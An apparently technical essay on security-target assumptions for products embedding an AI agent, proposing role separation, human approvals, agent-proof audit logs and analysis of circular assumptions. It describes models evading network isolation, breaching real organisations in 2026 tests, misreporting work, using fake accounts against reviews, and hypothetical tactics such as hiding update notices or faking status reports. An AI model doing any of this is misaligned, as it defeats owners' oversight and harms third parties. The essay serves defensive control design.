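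Certificate authorities faced a similar problem with people, because one dishonest administrator could issue certificates that let an impostor pass as any website or employee. The *Certificate Issuing and Management Components Protection Profile* (2011), based on a 2001 family of profiles by NIST and NSA, names authorised users as threat agents. One of the threats it lists is that an administrator, operator, officer or auditor makes errors or maliciously changes the configuration to allow security violations.

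The profile still assumes that these people are competent and know the policies, but it has no counterpart to A.NO_EVIL_ADM. It divides the work among roles so that no single person can do everything. Administrators manage accounts and configure auditing, officers approve certificates, and auditors maintain the logs. An optional operator role handles backups. The functional requirement FMT_SMR.2, "Restrictions on security roles", prevents any identity from holding two of the three main roles. Exporting a private key requires two people.

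An administrator who wants to hide something can reduce what the system records, but FAU_GEN.1 requires a record of every change to the audit settings. The administrator cannot delete that record, because FMT_MTD.1 lets only auditors read or delete the logs.

The design has three weaknesses that matter for a model. First, role separation applies to identities, and administrators create the accounts, so an administrator could set up a second identity as an officer, which the log would show only afterwards. Second, the profile lists FMT_SMR.2 among the requirements for the IT environment, although a security target may move it into the target of evaluation. If it stays in the environment, the laboratory does not test the separation. Third, the logs help only if somebody reads them, which the profile assumes. According to the profile, the design gives only "some protection" against malicious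 authorised users and is suitable where the risks are moderate to low.

### Replacing the assumption

The author can keep the assumption for people but drop it for the model. A suitable wording is: "The persons who hold the Security Administrator role are competent and do not act maliciously. The owner does not give credentials for that role to any model." The security target then needs a new threat: "The model uses its role, or access it has gained, to change the security functions or conceal such a change, contrary to the owner's policy."

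Four controls address this threat, and the catalogue in Part 2 of the standard covers most of what they need. The security functions have to enforce each control, because the model can disregard a rule in its instructions.

| Control | Functional requirements | A test from the model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Separate human and model roles | FMT_SMR.2 | Try to take on an administrator, approver or auditor role |
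| Limit what the model's role can change | FMT_MOF.1 for the behaviour of security functions, FMT_MTD.1 for their data, FMT_MSA.1 for security attributes | Try every management function that the role lacks |
| Require a second person for changes to security functions | FDP_ACC.1 and FDP_ACF.1, or a requirement that the author defines | Submit a change with no approval, or with only one |
| Keep audit records where the model cannot write | FAU_GEN.1, FAU_GEN.2 and FAU_STG.2, with FAU_STG_EXT.1 for sending records to another machine | Try to alter, delete or redirect the records |

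FMT_SMR.2 applies to identities, so a model with two accounts could hold two roles without breaking a rule that no identity holds both. The author should have the target mark each account as belonging to a person or a model, and bar every model account from the administrator, approver and auditor roles. Only a person should be able to create accounts or change the mark. The target cannot tell whether a person or a model is using an account, so the owner also has to keep people's credentials away from the agent. An agent that runs on an administrator's laptop may be able to reach them.

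**Limited powers.** The model's role might let it read status information, change routes and restart services. The role should not give it access to accounts, roles, audit settings, trusted certificates or update keys, or let it install older software. The *Role-Based Access Control Protection Profile* points out that separation of duties is impossible in a system with a fixed superuser, where anyone who occasionally needs more than ordinary privileges has to receive all of them. The developer must change such a system before writing the requirement. Evaluators should also look for indirect routes to greater privileges. For example, if the model can edit a script that later runs with an administrator's rights, it has those rights in practice.

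The catalogue does not appear to have a ready-made requirement for approval by two people. An author can write one as an access control rule that lets the target apply a proposed change only after recording approvals from the required number of human accounts. The model's proposal should not count as an approval. If a clerk asks the agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has considered it, so changes to accounts, keys or audit settings should also need approval from someone else.

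**Audit records.** The target should record the agent's actions from the commands carried out, not from the agent's description of them. FAU_GEN.2 ties each event to the identity of the user who caused it, so the agent needs its own account; otherwise its actions appear under a person's name. Authors who copy from older profiles should check the numbering, because the requirement to protect stored records is FAU_STG.1 in the certificate profile but FAU_STG.2 in ND iTC's profile, which follows CC:2022. They should also decide what happens when the log is full. The certificate profile requires the system to block all audited events except those an auditor performs. This preserves the evidence, but an agent that can generate thousands of events could fill the log to lock out the human administrators, so the author should limit the agent's request rate.

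A developer who claims conformance to the network device profile cannot add all this, because ND iTC demands exact conformance, which rules out functional requirements from outside the profile. ND iTC also does not allow changes to the threats and assumptions. The simplest solution is to keep the agent out of the Security Administrator role and state in the guidance that only people may hold it. The agent can then send its requests to a separate gateway that has its own security target and enforces the four controls. The gateway needs an administrator account on the router, so it must not contain a model that decides what to pass on. The developer could also give up the conformance claim or wait for an add-on module that ND iTC allows with its profile.

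### Approvers who tire or approve by habit

A strong objection to relying on administrators' approval is that people soon stop reading what they approve. An administrator who receives 50 requests a night will start to click "yes" without checking, and a control that passed its evaluation may then achieve very little. Evaluators can test whether the target refuses an unapproved change, but not whether the approver was paying attention. The security target therefore has to assume attentive approvers.

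Retries weaken an approver as they do a filter. If an approver has an independent 10% chance of letting through each harmful request, a model that can submit 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved. If the target suspends the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to about 27%. This limit is easy to test and helps even if the approver's judgement does not improve.

Asking the approver less often also helps. If the agent makes 200 changes a night and three of them affect security functions, the approver should see only those three. The target should treat silence as refusal and accept approvals only from human accounts, so that an automated reply like the one in AISI's simulation would not authorise anything.

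The approver also has to see the real change. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report accurately what it had done, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The product should generate the approval screen from the change itself and clearly separate the change from any explanation the model supplies. Evaluators can check this by submitting a change with a misleading description.

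These measures make the assumption about approvers more plausible but do not prove it. To test it, an owner can occasionally insert requests that approvers should refuse and count how many they approve. The target discards these requests whatever the answer. If the count is high, requiring more approvals will not help much, and the owner should instead remove powers from the model's role. Some changes, such as replacing the key used to check updates, are so rare that the model should have no way to request them.

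## Checking assumptions about the platform, the network and the premises

An agent without an administrator's role can still invalidate other assumptions in a security target. It may run software the developer assumed would never be on the device, or find a network connection everyone believed was closed. The author therefore has to check the remaining assumptions one at a time.

### Three questions for each assumption

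1. What fact has to be true?
2. Who or what keeps it true?
3. Does the model have any means of changing it, directly or through people and other software?

To find the fact, the author should read each assumption with its environment objective, because one is often clearer than the other. For example, ND iTC assumes that checks on the components of a distributed device take place "as appropriate", and only the objective assigns them to the Security Administrator.

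The author should be able to name the specific thing that keeps an assumption true, such as a lock, a setting or a person with a job title. If the author can't, there may be nothing keeping it true.

To find out whether the model can change the fact, the author draws an arrow from A to B whenever A can change B, then follows the arrows back from the fact. If any path leads to the model, the assumption depends on the model. Suppose a firewall rule keeps a server off the internet. A network engineer can change the rule, and the engineer acts on tickets, some of which the model writes. The engineer may well refuse a bad request, but the assumption then depends on the engineer's judgement. To remove the dependence on the model, the author has to break every path from the model to the fact, for example by having engineers accept firewall requests only from people.

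This search needs a complete list of what the model can use: its tools and accounts, the services it may contact, the files that other programs later run, and the people who act on what it writes. Services and people are the easiest to overlook. If the product runs in several places, such as a customer's server and a supplier's data centre, the author should repeat the search for each. CCMB also prefers authors to discuss assumptions separately for each distinct part of the environment when the target is physically distributed.

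The table applies the questions to the network device profile. The example is a router, physical or virtual, with a built-in agent that reads logs, writes scripts to diagnose faults, runs them on the router and can change some routes. The agent is not a Security Administrator.

| Assumption | Fact that has to be true | What keeps it true | How the model could change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
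| A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION | Nobody attacks the device or its cabling physically | Walls, locks, site staff | Only through people or networked door locks | Usually keep |
| A.LIMITED_FUNCTIONALITY | The device runs only its own networking software | The developer's design and the administrators' restraint | By writing and running scripts, which is its job | False from the start |
| A.ADMIN_CREDENTIALS_SECURE | Administrators' private keys are safe where they are stored | Access controls on those machines | By running on such a machine under an administrator's account | Keep if the agent runs elsewhere |
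| A.REGULAR_UPDATES | An administrator regularly installs security updates | The manufacturer's notices and the staff's schedule | By omitting a notice, postponing the work or reporting it as done | Keep if people receive the notices and check versions themselves |
| A.VS_ISOLATION | The virtualisation system separates virtual machines and withstands the software in them | Its design and settings | By exploiting a flaw in it | Keep only with separate evidence |
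| A.VS_CORRECT_CONFIGURATION | The virtualisation system and virtual machines have the right settings | Their administrator | By editing templates that the administrator applies | Keep if people review and recheck the settings |
| A.COMPONENTS_RUNNING | Someone checks that every component and its audit functions are running | The Security Administrator | By stopping a component between checks or writing a false status report | Rewrite, with an interval and a separate monitor |
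| A.RESIDUAL_INFORMATION | Discarded equipment gives nobody access to old secrets | The administrator who wipes it | By copying secrets into notes that the wiping misses | Keep, but include the agent's stored data |
| A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION | Other measures protect the traffic that passes through | Firewalls and encryption elsewhere | By sending traffic along a route that avoids a firewall | Keep if the target limits the routes the agent can set |

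A.VS_REGULAR_UPDATES, which covers updates to the virtualisation system, gives the same result as A.REGULAR_UPDATES. The profile's two other assumptions concern trust in administrators.

### Why limited functionality fails at once

A.LIMITED_FUNCTIONALITY concerns only whether administrators install or run unrelated software. The matching environment objective from ND iTC is stricter because it rules out any general-purpose computing capabilities on the device, such as compilers or user applications, except for services needed to operate, administer and support the device.

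An agent that writes and runs scripts needs an interpreter, which is a general-purpose computing capability. Each script is also software that did not exist when the laboratory examined the device. The assumption therefore becomes false the first time somebody uses the agent as intended, even if the model behaves perfectly.

The assumption restricts only administrators, and the agent is not one, but the objective describes the device no matter who uses it. A developer might argue that the interpreter is a service required for administration, and an evaluator could accept this for the interpreter itself. But if the exception also covers everything the agent writes, the objective excludes almost nothing.

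The profile has no requirements against threats that its assumptions exclude, so the laboratory had no reason to check whether a router was protected against a hostile program already running on it. A router that passed may have little such protection.

One solution is to limit the agent to a fixed list of diagnostic commands, such as testing whether an address responds. The target must check the arguments as well as the command names, because some diagnostic tools can write files or start other programs. If the agent needs to write code, the developer can run that code on a separate machine that can reach the router only through the router's management interface, which the laboratory has tested.

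### Isolation by the virtualisation system

A virtual router consists of the software inside one virtual machine. The virtualisation system below it can usually read its memory, change its files and switch it off, and the router can do little to stop this. If the developer leaves the virtualisation system outside the boundary, the security target therefore has to include the assumption that it works.

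ND iTC assumes that the virtualisation system separates the virtual machines, restricts each one to its own virtual networks, and "adequately protects itself from software running inside VMs on the same platform". For an ordinary virtual router, the concern is software in a neighbouring virtual machine. When the router contains an agent, the attack may come from the router itself, which ND iTC's wording also covers.

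The assumption is about the strength of the virtualisation system and does not depend on the model behaving well. It may be true, but the laboratory will not test it, even though the owner would rely on this barrier if the agent misbehaved. "Adequately" also has no fixed meaning, since a barrier that is adequate against a faulty program may not be against a model that can find new vulnerabilities.

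A buyer can support the assumption with a separate evaluation of the virtualisation system if the evaluators attacked it from inside a virtual machine with skills comparable to the model's. ND iTC also lets developers include the virtualisation system inside the boundary, but it must then meet the relevant functional requirements.

The assumption does not cover services that the virtual machine is allowed to contact, such as a server that supplies software packages. If such a service has wider access than the virtual machine, a model that takes control of the service gains that access without breaking the virtualisation system. The author needs a separate entry for each of these services.

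**Correct configuration.** Even a strong virtualisation system protects little if its settings are wrong. Under the matching objective, the Security Administrator ensures that staff remove unnecessary virtual hardware, turn off unused communication between virtual machines and set up the virtual networks properly. Many companies keep such settings in template files, so an agent that can edit a template can change the configuration the next time an administrator applies the template.

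ND iTC also warns about features such as cloning and save/restore. Restoring a saved copy of a router can bring back old software and old passwords, and erase audit records that exist only on the router. An agent that can request a restore can therefore undo a security update without permission to install software. The author should require a person to approve every restore and someone to check the router's software version afterwards.

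### Why physical protection largely survives

The physical protection assumption relies on walls, locks and site staff, none of which depend on the router's software. For a virtual router, the assumption applies to the machine that hosts it. A model that does not control a robot cannot unplug a cable itself, so it has to act through people or networked building systems.

Both are possible in some companies. An agent that writes work orders could get a technician to move a cable or send a supposedly faulty disk to the wrong address. An agent that can reach the door control system might unlock the server room. The owner can require technicians to check with a person before acting on any order to open, move or recable the router, and can keep door control on a network that the agent cannot reach. With both measures in place, the assumption is about as safe as it is for an ordinary router.

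Under the environment objective, physical security has to match the value of the device and its data. A router is more attractive to thieves if its agent stores credentials for 50 other machines, so the room that houses it may need better locks.

### Assumptions that depend on the staff's own information

**Credentials.** A laptop normally protects an administrator's key from its other users, but not from programs the administrator starts, so an agent running under the administrator's account can usually read the file that holds the key. A hardware token stops the agent from copying the key, but the agent may still be able to use it while the token is plugged in, unless the token requires a touch each time. It is simpler to run the agent on a machine that holds no administrators' keys. ND iTC's wording covers only private keys, so an author who is free to change it should add passwords and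 session tokens.

**Updates.** The staff can't install an update they don't know about. If they rely on the agent to summarise the manufacturer's important notices and it leaves one out, the router stays vulnerable even though every administrator is doing their job. The owner can have the notices sent directly to a person, who checks the router's version against the manufacturer's list without using the agent.

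**Running components.** ND iTC sets no interval for checking that all components of a distributed device are running. If a person checks once a day at a random time, and the agent stops an audit component for ten minutes, the person has about a 0.7% chance of catching it (10 minutes out of 1,440). An agent that knows the schedule can avoid even this risk. The target should require a separate monitor that checks every component at short intervals and alerts a person directly. The agent should not be able to configure the monitor or answer its alerts.

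### "Not connected to an untrusted network"

The network device profile does not assume that the device stays off untrusted networks, because routers and firewalls often connect to them. For other products, CCMB gives staying off untrusted networks as an example of a connectivity assumption.

"Connected" is ambiguous, because a computer with no direct link to the internet may still be able to send requests to a server that has one. Ordinary software will rarely use such an indirect path unless its developer intended it to, but an agent trying to complete a task may search for one. The author should therefore say whether the assumption covers indirect paths. If the product calls a supplier's model over the internet, the assumption is false.

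In several prominent AI incidents of 2026, a test environment assumed to be closed turned out not to be. No certified products were involved, but the people responsible had relied on this assumption in the same way as the author of a security target would.

### Connections that people left open

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations (see also PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). The tests ran in or with an environment built by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. Anthropic had assumed that the environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between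 the two companies.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until the review in late July. The affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. A fourth incident, from January, was found later, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first review had missed this incident because it left out a set of transcripts. The assumption had therefore been false for about six months before anyone noticed.

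Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports a similar accident in May, when Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular said that the model should not have been able to get online, but that internet access was unintentionally available. Irregular told the affected AI developers in late July. The public learned of the accident only in September, when a newspaper asked Google about it.

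Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Google's view that the model "acted appropriately" because it stopped once it identified the systems as real. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual attacks. Either way, the assumption about the network was false before the model acted.

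Anthropic had also told its models that they had no internet access. When the models reached real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the simulation. One model nearly concluded that the systems were real, but then reasoned its way back to thinking they were simulated. A false assumption about the environment is therefore more dangerous if the agent's instructions repeat it. A product's guidance should tell the agent which systems it may touch, not that everything it can reach is safe. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. AISI's later results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that such a statement helps but is not reliable.

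### Connections that models opened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had assumed that the test machines were isolated from the internet and, in most cases, that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. It had tested the isolation, but the machines could contact an internal service that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. The agents used this service to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. Regular updates would not have prevented this, because some of the vulnerabilities the agents used were previously unknown.

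According to OpenAI, the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May, and the security alert that led to the discovery of the full incident came 54 days later, on 19 July. An internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in July did not know what that access meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

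In a related outage in early July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter access controls. The agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete. A check that every component was running would have detected the outage, but it would have passed a few days later even though the agents had internet access again.

A test before the models started would probably have caught the open connections in the Anthropic and Gemini cases, because they were already there. In OpenAI's case, a test of direct connections would have passed. The indirect path existed from the beginning, but the models had to find and exploit weaknesses to use it. An author who expects a model to do this cannot rely on a single check at installation, however thorough.

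### Were these only operational errors?

A defender of the Common Criteria could reply that people made mistakes in running these environments, and that no method of writing assumptions can prevent such mistakes. If a company assumes that a door is locked and somebody leaves it open, the person who left it open is at fault.

The companies' accounts partly support this. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular attributes its customers' cases to one underlying issue in one test scenario. It also argues that a misconfigured environment is a different failure from an escape from a working one.

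The open connections were human errors, as the reply says, but the wording of an assumption affects how long such errors last. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. A sentence such as "the environment is isolated" allows this, because both sides can accept it while each believes the other is responsible for the isolation. Answering the second of the three questions, about who keeps the fact true, would have required them to name someone.

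An error also has different consequences when the product contains an agent. If someone accidentally connects an ordinary server to the internet, nothing happens until an attacker finds it. An agent may find the connection from the inside while looking for a way to finish its task. This was rare in Anthropic's tests, at about one in 23,500 runs in the first review, but a company that runs an agent all day will soon reach that many runs.

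The reply is weakest for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI lists the models' own behaviour among the main causes, including their persistence on tasks that appeared impossible. People also made mistakes, and better escalation might have ended the incident in May. If a target contains a model like the ones in that incident, it is unrealistic to assume that the environment will stay isolated, and an evaluator can object to the assumption under clause 7.1.4.

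### What a security target could have required

The author could have replaced the assumption with a short list of permitted connections and a functional requirement that the target block all others. The catalogue's information flow control components, FDP_IFC.1 and FDP_IFF.1, suit this requirement. The security functions have to enforce the list outside the model's process. Evaluators can then try to reach an unlisted address from the agent's account, both directly and through each permitted service.

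The target could also test its surroundings. An author can use the catalogue's FPT_TEE.1 component to require the target to check properties of external entities at start-up and at intervals. Here, the target would try to reach several outside addresses before starting the agent, and refuse to start it if any answered. This would probably have stopped the tests that Anthropic and Google believed were offline. It would not have found OpenAI's indirect path, and a test that gets no answer shows only that those addresses were unreachable at the time.

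People must do some of this work themselves, and the environment objective should specify who. A possible wording is: "The owner's network manager confirms, before first use and after every network change, that the target can reach only the listed services. The manager does not use the agent for this check." The manager should also record what each listed service can reach, because a model that controls the service may be able to reach the same things. OpenAI now aims to build its networks so that taking over one service is not enough to reach the internet.

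CCMB accepts in clause 7.2.7 that an author can mitigate a threat by ensuring that someone always detects a successful attack in time to respond. The security target could therefore require a record of every outgoing connection, stored where the agent cannot change it, and an alert to a person when an unlisted address appears. Anthropic lists closer monitoring and more thorough review of its network logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

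An alert does little good if the agent keeps acting while people discuss it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that issues one command a second can issue 1,800 in that time. The security target should therefore require the agent's connections to be cut automatically and let a person restore them.

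SC Media's commentary adds that a testing company that discovers a wrong setting months later should be able to tell which runs it affected. That ability would have shortened the investigations. The network device profile already requires the device to record changes to its own configuration, but not changes to the network around it. A security target could also require the product to record its permitted connections and the results of its connection tests each time the agent starts.

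Some owners can disconnect the agent from the internet. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has cut live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident it can control and track them. A complete ban is easier to check than a list of permitted services. A product that depends on a supplier's online model cannot be fully disconnected, so the security target's author should list the supplier's service as a permitted connection and drop the claim that the product is isolated.

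## Telling false assumptions from circular ones

If a router's built-in agent leaves a security notice out of its summary for the staff, the assumption that they keep the router up to date can fail. How much this matters depends on which threat the assumption was meant to counter. If the threat is a stranger on the internet, the agent has weakened a defence against someone else, but if it is the agent itself, the author was relying on the agent to help restrain itself.

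### The two definitions

The general claim of a security target, that *F* and *E* together imply *P*, covers the whole security problem. An author also has to make a similar claim for each threat. Write *T* for the threat, *S* for "the security functions that address this threat work correctly", and *E*, as before, for "the environment achieves its objectives", which includes upholding the assumptions. The claim is then

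*S* and *E* together imply that *T* does not succeed.

An assumption in *E* is **false** if the model can make it untrue. It may be true today, but the security argument holds only if it stays true for as long as the product is in use. The model can break an assumption without misbehaving. The agent's ordinary scripts, for example, break the assumption of limited functionality.

An assumption is **circular** if *T* is the model acting against its owner and only the absence of *T* keeps the assumption true.

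A claim that rests on a circular assumption is still logically valid. Whenever *T* occurs, the model is acting against its owner, so the assumption fails and *E* is false. In logic, an implication with a false premise counts as true whatever its conclusion, so evaluators who check the argument will find no mistake. But the buyer learns nothing from it about what happens when *T* occurs, which is the one case it was written for.

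One way to test for this is to cross out *S*. If *E* alone rules out *T*, the argument would hold equally well for a product without the security functions. The test works only if the author has first written down what keeps each assumption true. For example, the assumption "The audit records are complete" doesn't mention the model, even if the model writes the records.

Every circular assumption is also false in the sense defined here, because the model can break it by misbehaving. But many false assumptions aren't circular, because the author relies on them to counter a different threat.

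| Assumption | Threat | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Staff install security updates, and learn of them from the agent | An outsider exploits a known flaw | False |
| Staff install security updates, and learn of them from the agent | The agent exploits a known flaw to escape its limits | False and circular |
| Staff install security updates, and learn of them directly from the manufacturer | The agent exploits a known flaw to escape its limits | Neither, if the agent has no other way to interfere |
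| The router runs only its own software, but the agent writes scripts | An outsider exploits a program on the router | False |

The author therefore has to check assumptions against threats in pairs. For each threat, the author should list every assumption that the argument uses, including those that seem too obvious to mention. The tracing that CCMB requires supplies only part of this list, because it links objectives to threats and to assumptions, but never links an assumption directly to a threat.

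### Three forms of circularity

**The author assumes that the threat is absent.** In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) use the example of a personnel system that must show its data only to human resources staff. The first design did not identify users, so they could not prove that the system met this requirement. They considered three remedies: a guard on the door, a check of each user's credentials, or an assumption that all users belong to human resources. The assumption would have completed the proof by taking for granted what the requirement was supposed to ensure. Haley and colleagues call that option "dubious at best" and choose the credentials check.

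A security target is circular in the same way if it lists the threat that a model misuses its administrator role but assumes that all administrators, including the model, lack malicious intent. ND iTC makes that assumption without being circular, because its profile lists no threat from malicious administrators and openly leaves the case out.

CCMB does accept removing the threat agent as a way to counter a threat, for example by taking machines off a network they often crash. But in that case somebody removes the machines, and a buyer can check that they are gone.

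**The model operates its own control.** ND iTC's objective for trusted administrators makes them responsible for monitoring whether any certificate in the device's trust store has been revoked and for removing those that can no longer be trusted. If an agent in this role loads an attacker's certificate, the same agent is responsible for removing it.

Giving the job to a second copy of the model helps little, because whatever misled the first copy may also mislead the second. A model from another supplier would probably be better, but the author would still have to show that the two are unlikely to fail together.

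**The model supplies the evidence.** Haley and colleagues tried their method on a British air traffic control project that was considering a system in which aircraft work out their own positions by satellite and broadcast them. Controllers would know an aircraft's position only from its own reports. The project considered deliberate false reports an unacceptable terrorism risk, since an aircraft could appear to follow one track while flying another.

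The proposed remedy was to calculate the position from differences in when several ground receivers pick up each transmission. These differences do not depend on what the message contains. The team then found ways to defeat this check, such as using several transmitters to imitate one or disturbing the receivers' clocks. Conventional radar would counter these attacks because it detects whether something is there.

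An agent that reports "all updates installed" is in the same position as the aircraft. A separate machine that reads the router's software version is better evidence, provided that the agent can't change what the router answers. For virtual routers, ND iTC suggests using the virtualisation system to look for malware from outside the virtual machine. It also defines an external audit server as one where the device no longer has access to the records, so an agent on the router cannot rewrite records that have already left. It may still be able to falsify or stop later ones. (A similar problem arises in the evaluation itself if a model writes the documents that the evaluators read.)

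### Drawing the dependencies

Haley and colleagues divide a security argument into two parts. The outer argument is a formal proof that the system, as described, meets its security requirement. The inner arguments are informal and support the premises of that proof. A security target contains something like the outer argument, but it need not contain inner arguments for its assumptions, because the evaluation takes the assumptions as true. Security target authors who want to find circular assumptions still have to write the inner arguments.

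For each claim, Haley and colleagues ask why it is true and what happens if it is not. Each answer is another claim that may need support, but the chain has to end somewhere, and they call the unsupported claim at its end a trust assumption. It is a choice to trust some part of the world to behave as expected. The choice can be implicit, as when analysts trust the compiler by leaving it out of a security analysis. Most would do so, although Ken Thompson described in his 1983 Turing Award lecture how a compiler could insert backdoors into other programs.

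An objection that nobody answers also becomes an implicit trust assumption. In the personnel example, one objection was that a member of staff might be dishonest. Haley and colleagues answered it by having the system log every use of staff credentials and immediately email the human resources director about any use from outside the department. This works against a dishonest person, but an AI assistant that holds such credentials and also sorts the director's email could hide the warning.

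In a circular argument, each claim rests on another, and the chain leads back to the model without ever reaching a trust assumption. This can make the argument look better supported than an honest one that ends in an open assumption.

A drawing makes the circle visible. As in the search for false assumptions, an arrow from A to B means that A can change B. The author now adds the controls:

1. Draw the model once, however many accounts, job titles or copies it has. Two copies drawn as separate boxes can hide a loop.
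2. Draw each control that restrains the model, with an arrow from the control to the model.
3. Ask why each control works, and draw an arrow to it from everything it needs.
4. Repeat the question for each new item until every chain ends at something the model cannot change, or returns to the model.

For the agent that summarises security notices, one chain looks like this:

agent → staff's knowledge of updates → updates installed → router software without known flaws → limits on the agent → agent

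The chain leads back to its start, so the assumption about updates is circular when the author uses it to support the limits on the agent. If the manufacturer sends its notices directly to a person who doesn't use the agent's summaries, the first arrow disappears and the assumption is no longer circular.

The router may also lock an account after several wrong passwords. The lock depends on software without known flaws too, so the drawing contains a path from the agent to the lock. But if the lock restrains only outsiders who guess passwords, no arrow runs from it back to the agent, and the assumption about updates is false but not circular.

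Cutting one arrow breaks a loop only if no other path replaces it. For example, an agent that can restore an old copy of the router's software doesn't need to hide a notice. The author should therefore check for loops again after every design change.

It also helps if someone who did not design the product asks the questions. Haley and colleagues found that experts sometimes failed to question an assumption because the system had always behaved that way, while outsiders were more likely to ask why. They also found that drawing each countermeasure next to the objection it answered led the team to consider separately problems that they should have considered together. In a product with an agent, several assumptions are often connected because one party keeps them all true. Five of ND iTC's nine environment objectives assign work to administrators. If an agent does all of that work, a drawing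 will show that all five objectives depend on the agent.

### Five assumptions with one cause

Suppose, for illustration, that an argument uses five assumptions, each of which fails with probability 0.02, and that the threat succeeds with probability 0.01 even if all five hold.

If the failures are independent, the probability that all five assumptions hold and the threat also fails is 0.98⁵ × 0.99, or about 0.895. The chance that something goes wrong is therefore about 0.105. The probability that all five assumptions fail together is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion.

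Now suppose there is a 0.02 probability that the model's misconduct breaks all five assumptions, and that nothing else breaks any of them. The chance that something goes wrong falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.030, but the chance that all five assumptions fail together rises to 0.02, about six million times as high as before.

| Event | Independent failures | Misconduct breaks all five |
|---|---|---|
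| An assumption fails, or the threat succeeds anyway | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| All five assumptions fail | 3.2 in a billion | 0.02 |
| All five assumptions fail, given that the model misbehaves | 3.2 in a billion | 1 |

The first row matters if the argument needs all five assumptions, because a single failure then breaks it. The figure in that row improves when the failures have a common cause, because they all happen on the same few occasions. An author who calculated only that figure could conclude that the circular design was safer.

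The second row matters if any one of the five assumptions would be enough to stop the threat. If they fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply, so a sixth independent assumption would make total failure 50 times less likely. But if the model's misconduct breaks the sixth along with the other five, the probability of total failure stays at 0.02 and the sixth adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that if the failures of ten AI safety techniques are perfectly correlated, using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

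The last row matters most when *T* is the model's misconduct, because a buyer wants to know whether the protection works when the model misbehaves. In the right-hand column, it fails every time. The overall figure of 0.030 looks reassuring only because the model behaved well in 98% of cases, when there was nothing to protect against.

CCMB accepts reducing a threat agent's motivation as a way to diminish a threat, which partly supports a developer who might argue that making misconduct rarer is also a form of protection. If better training reduced the chance of misconduct from 0.02 to 0.001, the owner would be much safer, but none of the improvement would come from the five assumptions. It would all come from the model, so the developer would need evidence about the model's behaviour, which is hard to obtain.

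An independent assumption can help a great deal even if it is not very reliable. Suppose misconduct breaks only four of the five assumptions, and the fifth is kept true by a person who doesn't rely on the agent but fails one time in ten. If any one assumption is enough to stop the threat, the protection now works in nine out of ten cases of misconduct instead of none. The chance that all five fail drops from 0.02 to 0.002, even though this person fails five times as often as each of the original assumptions did. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* likewise recommends that researchers often prefer a technique that fails independently of the others to one that fails less often but at the same time as the others.

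### When parts of a product may depend on each other

Some circular assumptions are harmless, since two ordinary components can correctly rely on each other. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that mutual dependence is a known source of unsound proofs, but Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had earlier established conditions under which proofs that rely on it are valid.

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) considers components that each guarantee something as long as their surroundings behave properly. Each component's surroundings include the other components, so proving that one keeps its guarantee relies on the guarantees of the rest. Abadi and Lamport call this reasoning circular.

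Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) gives a simple example. One process controls a number *c* and another controls a number *d*, and both numbers start at 0. The first process guarantees that *c* will always be 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees that *d* will always be 0 if *c* is always 0. Both numbers must then stay at 0, however the processes work internally, because whichever process changed its number first would break its guarantee while the other number was still 0, and neither process ever does that.

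The result is different if each process promises "eventually 1" instead of "always 0". Suppose that each process only copies the other's number. Each keeps its new promise, because *c* would eventually become 1 if *d* did, and *d* would if *c* did. But both numbers stay at 0 forever, and there is no moment at which either process first breaks its promise. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

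*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the first argument precise by counting steps. A component must meet its guarantee for the first *n* + 1 steps if its environment has met its own for the first *n*. Before the first step, neither process has violated its guarantee, so both must meet theirs at step 1. If both have met their guarantees for *n* steps, both must also meet them at step *n* + 1. By induction, neither process ever violates its guarantee.

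In plain language, the reasoning is valid under these conditions:

- Each assumption rules out something that must never happen, so that any breach occurs at a definite moment.
- Only a component's surroundings can break the assumptions about them, and only the component itself can break its guarantee.
- The components are distinct.
- The guarantees, together with any assumption about the world outside the whole system, are enough to make each component's own assumptions true.
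- Every component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings keep to the assumptions.

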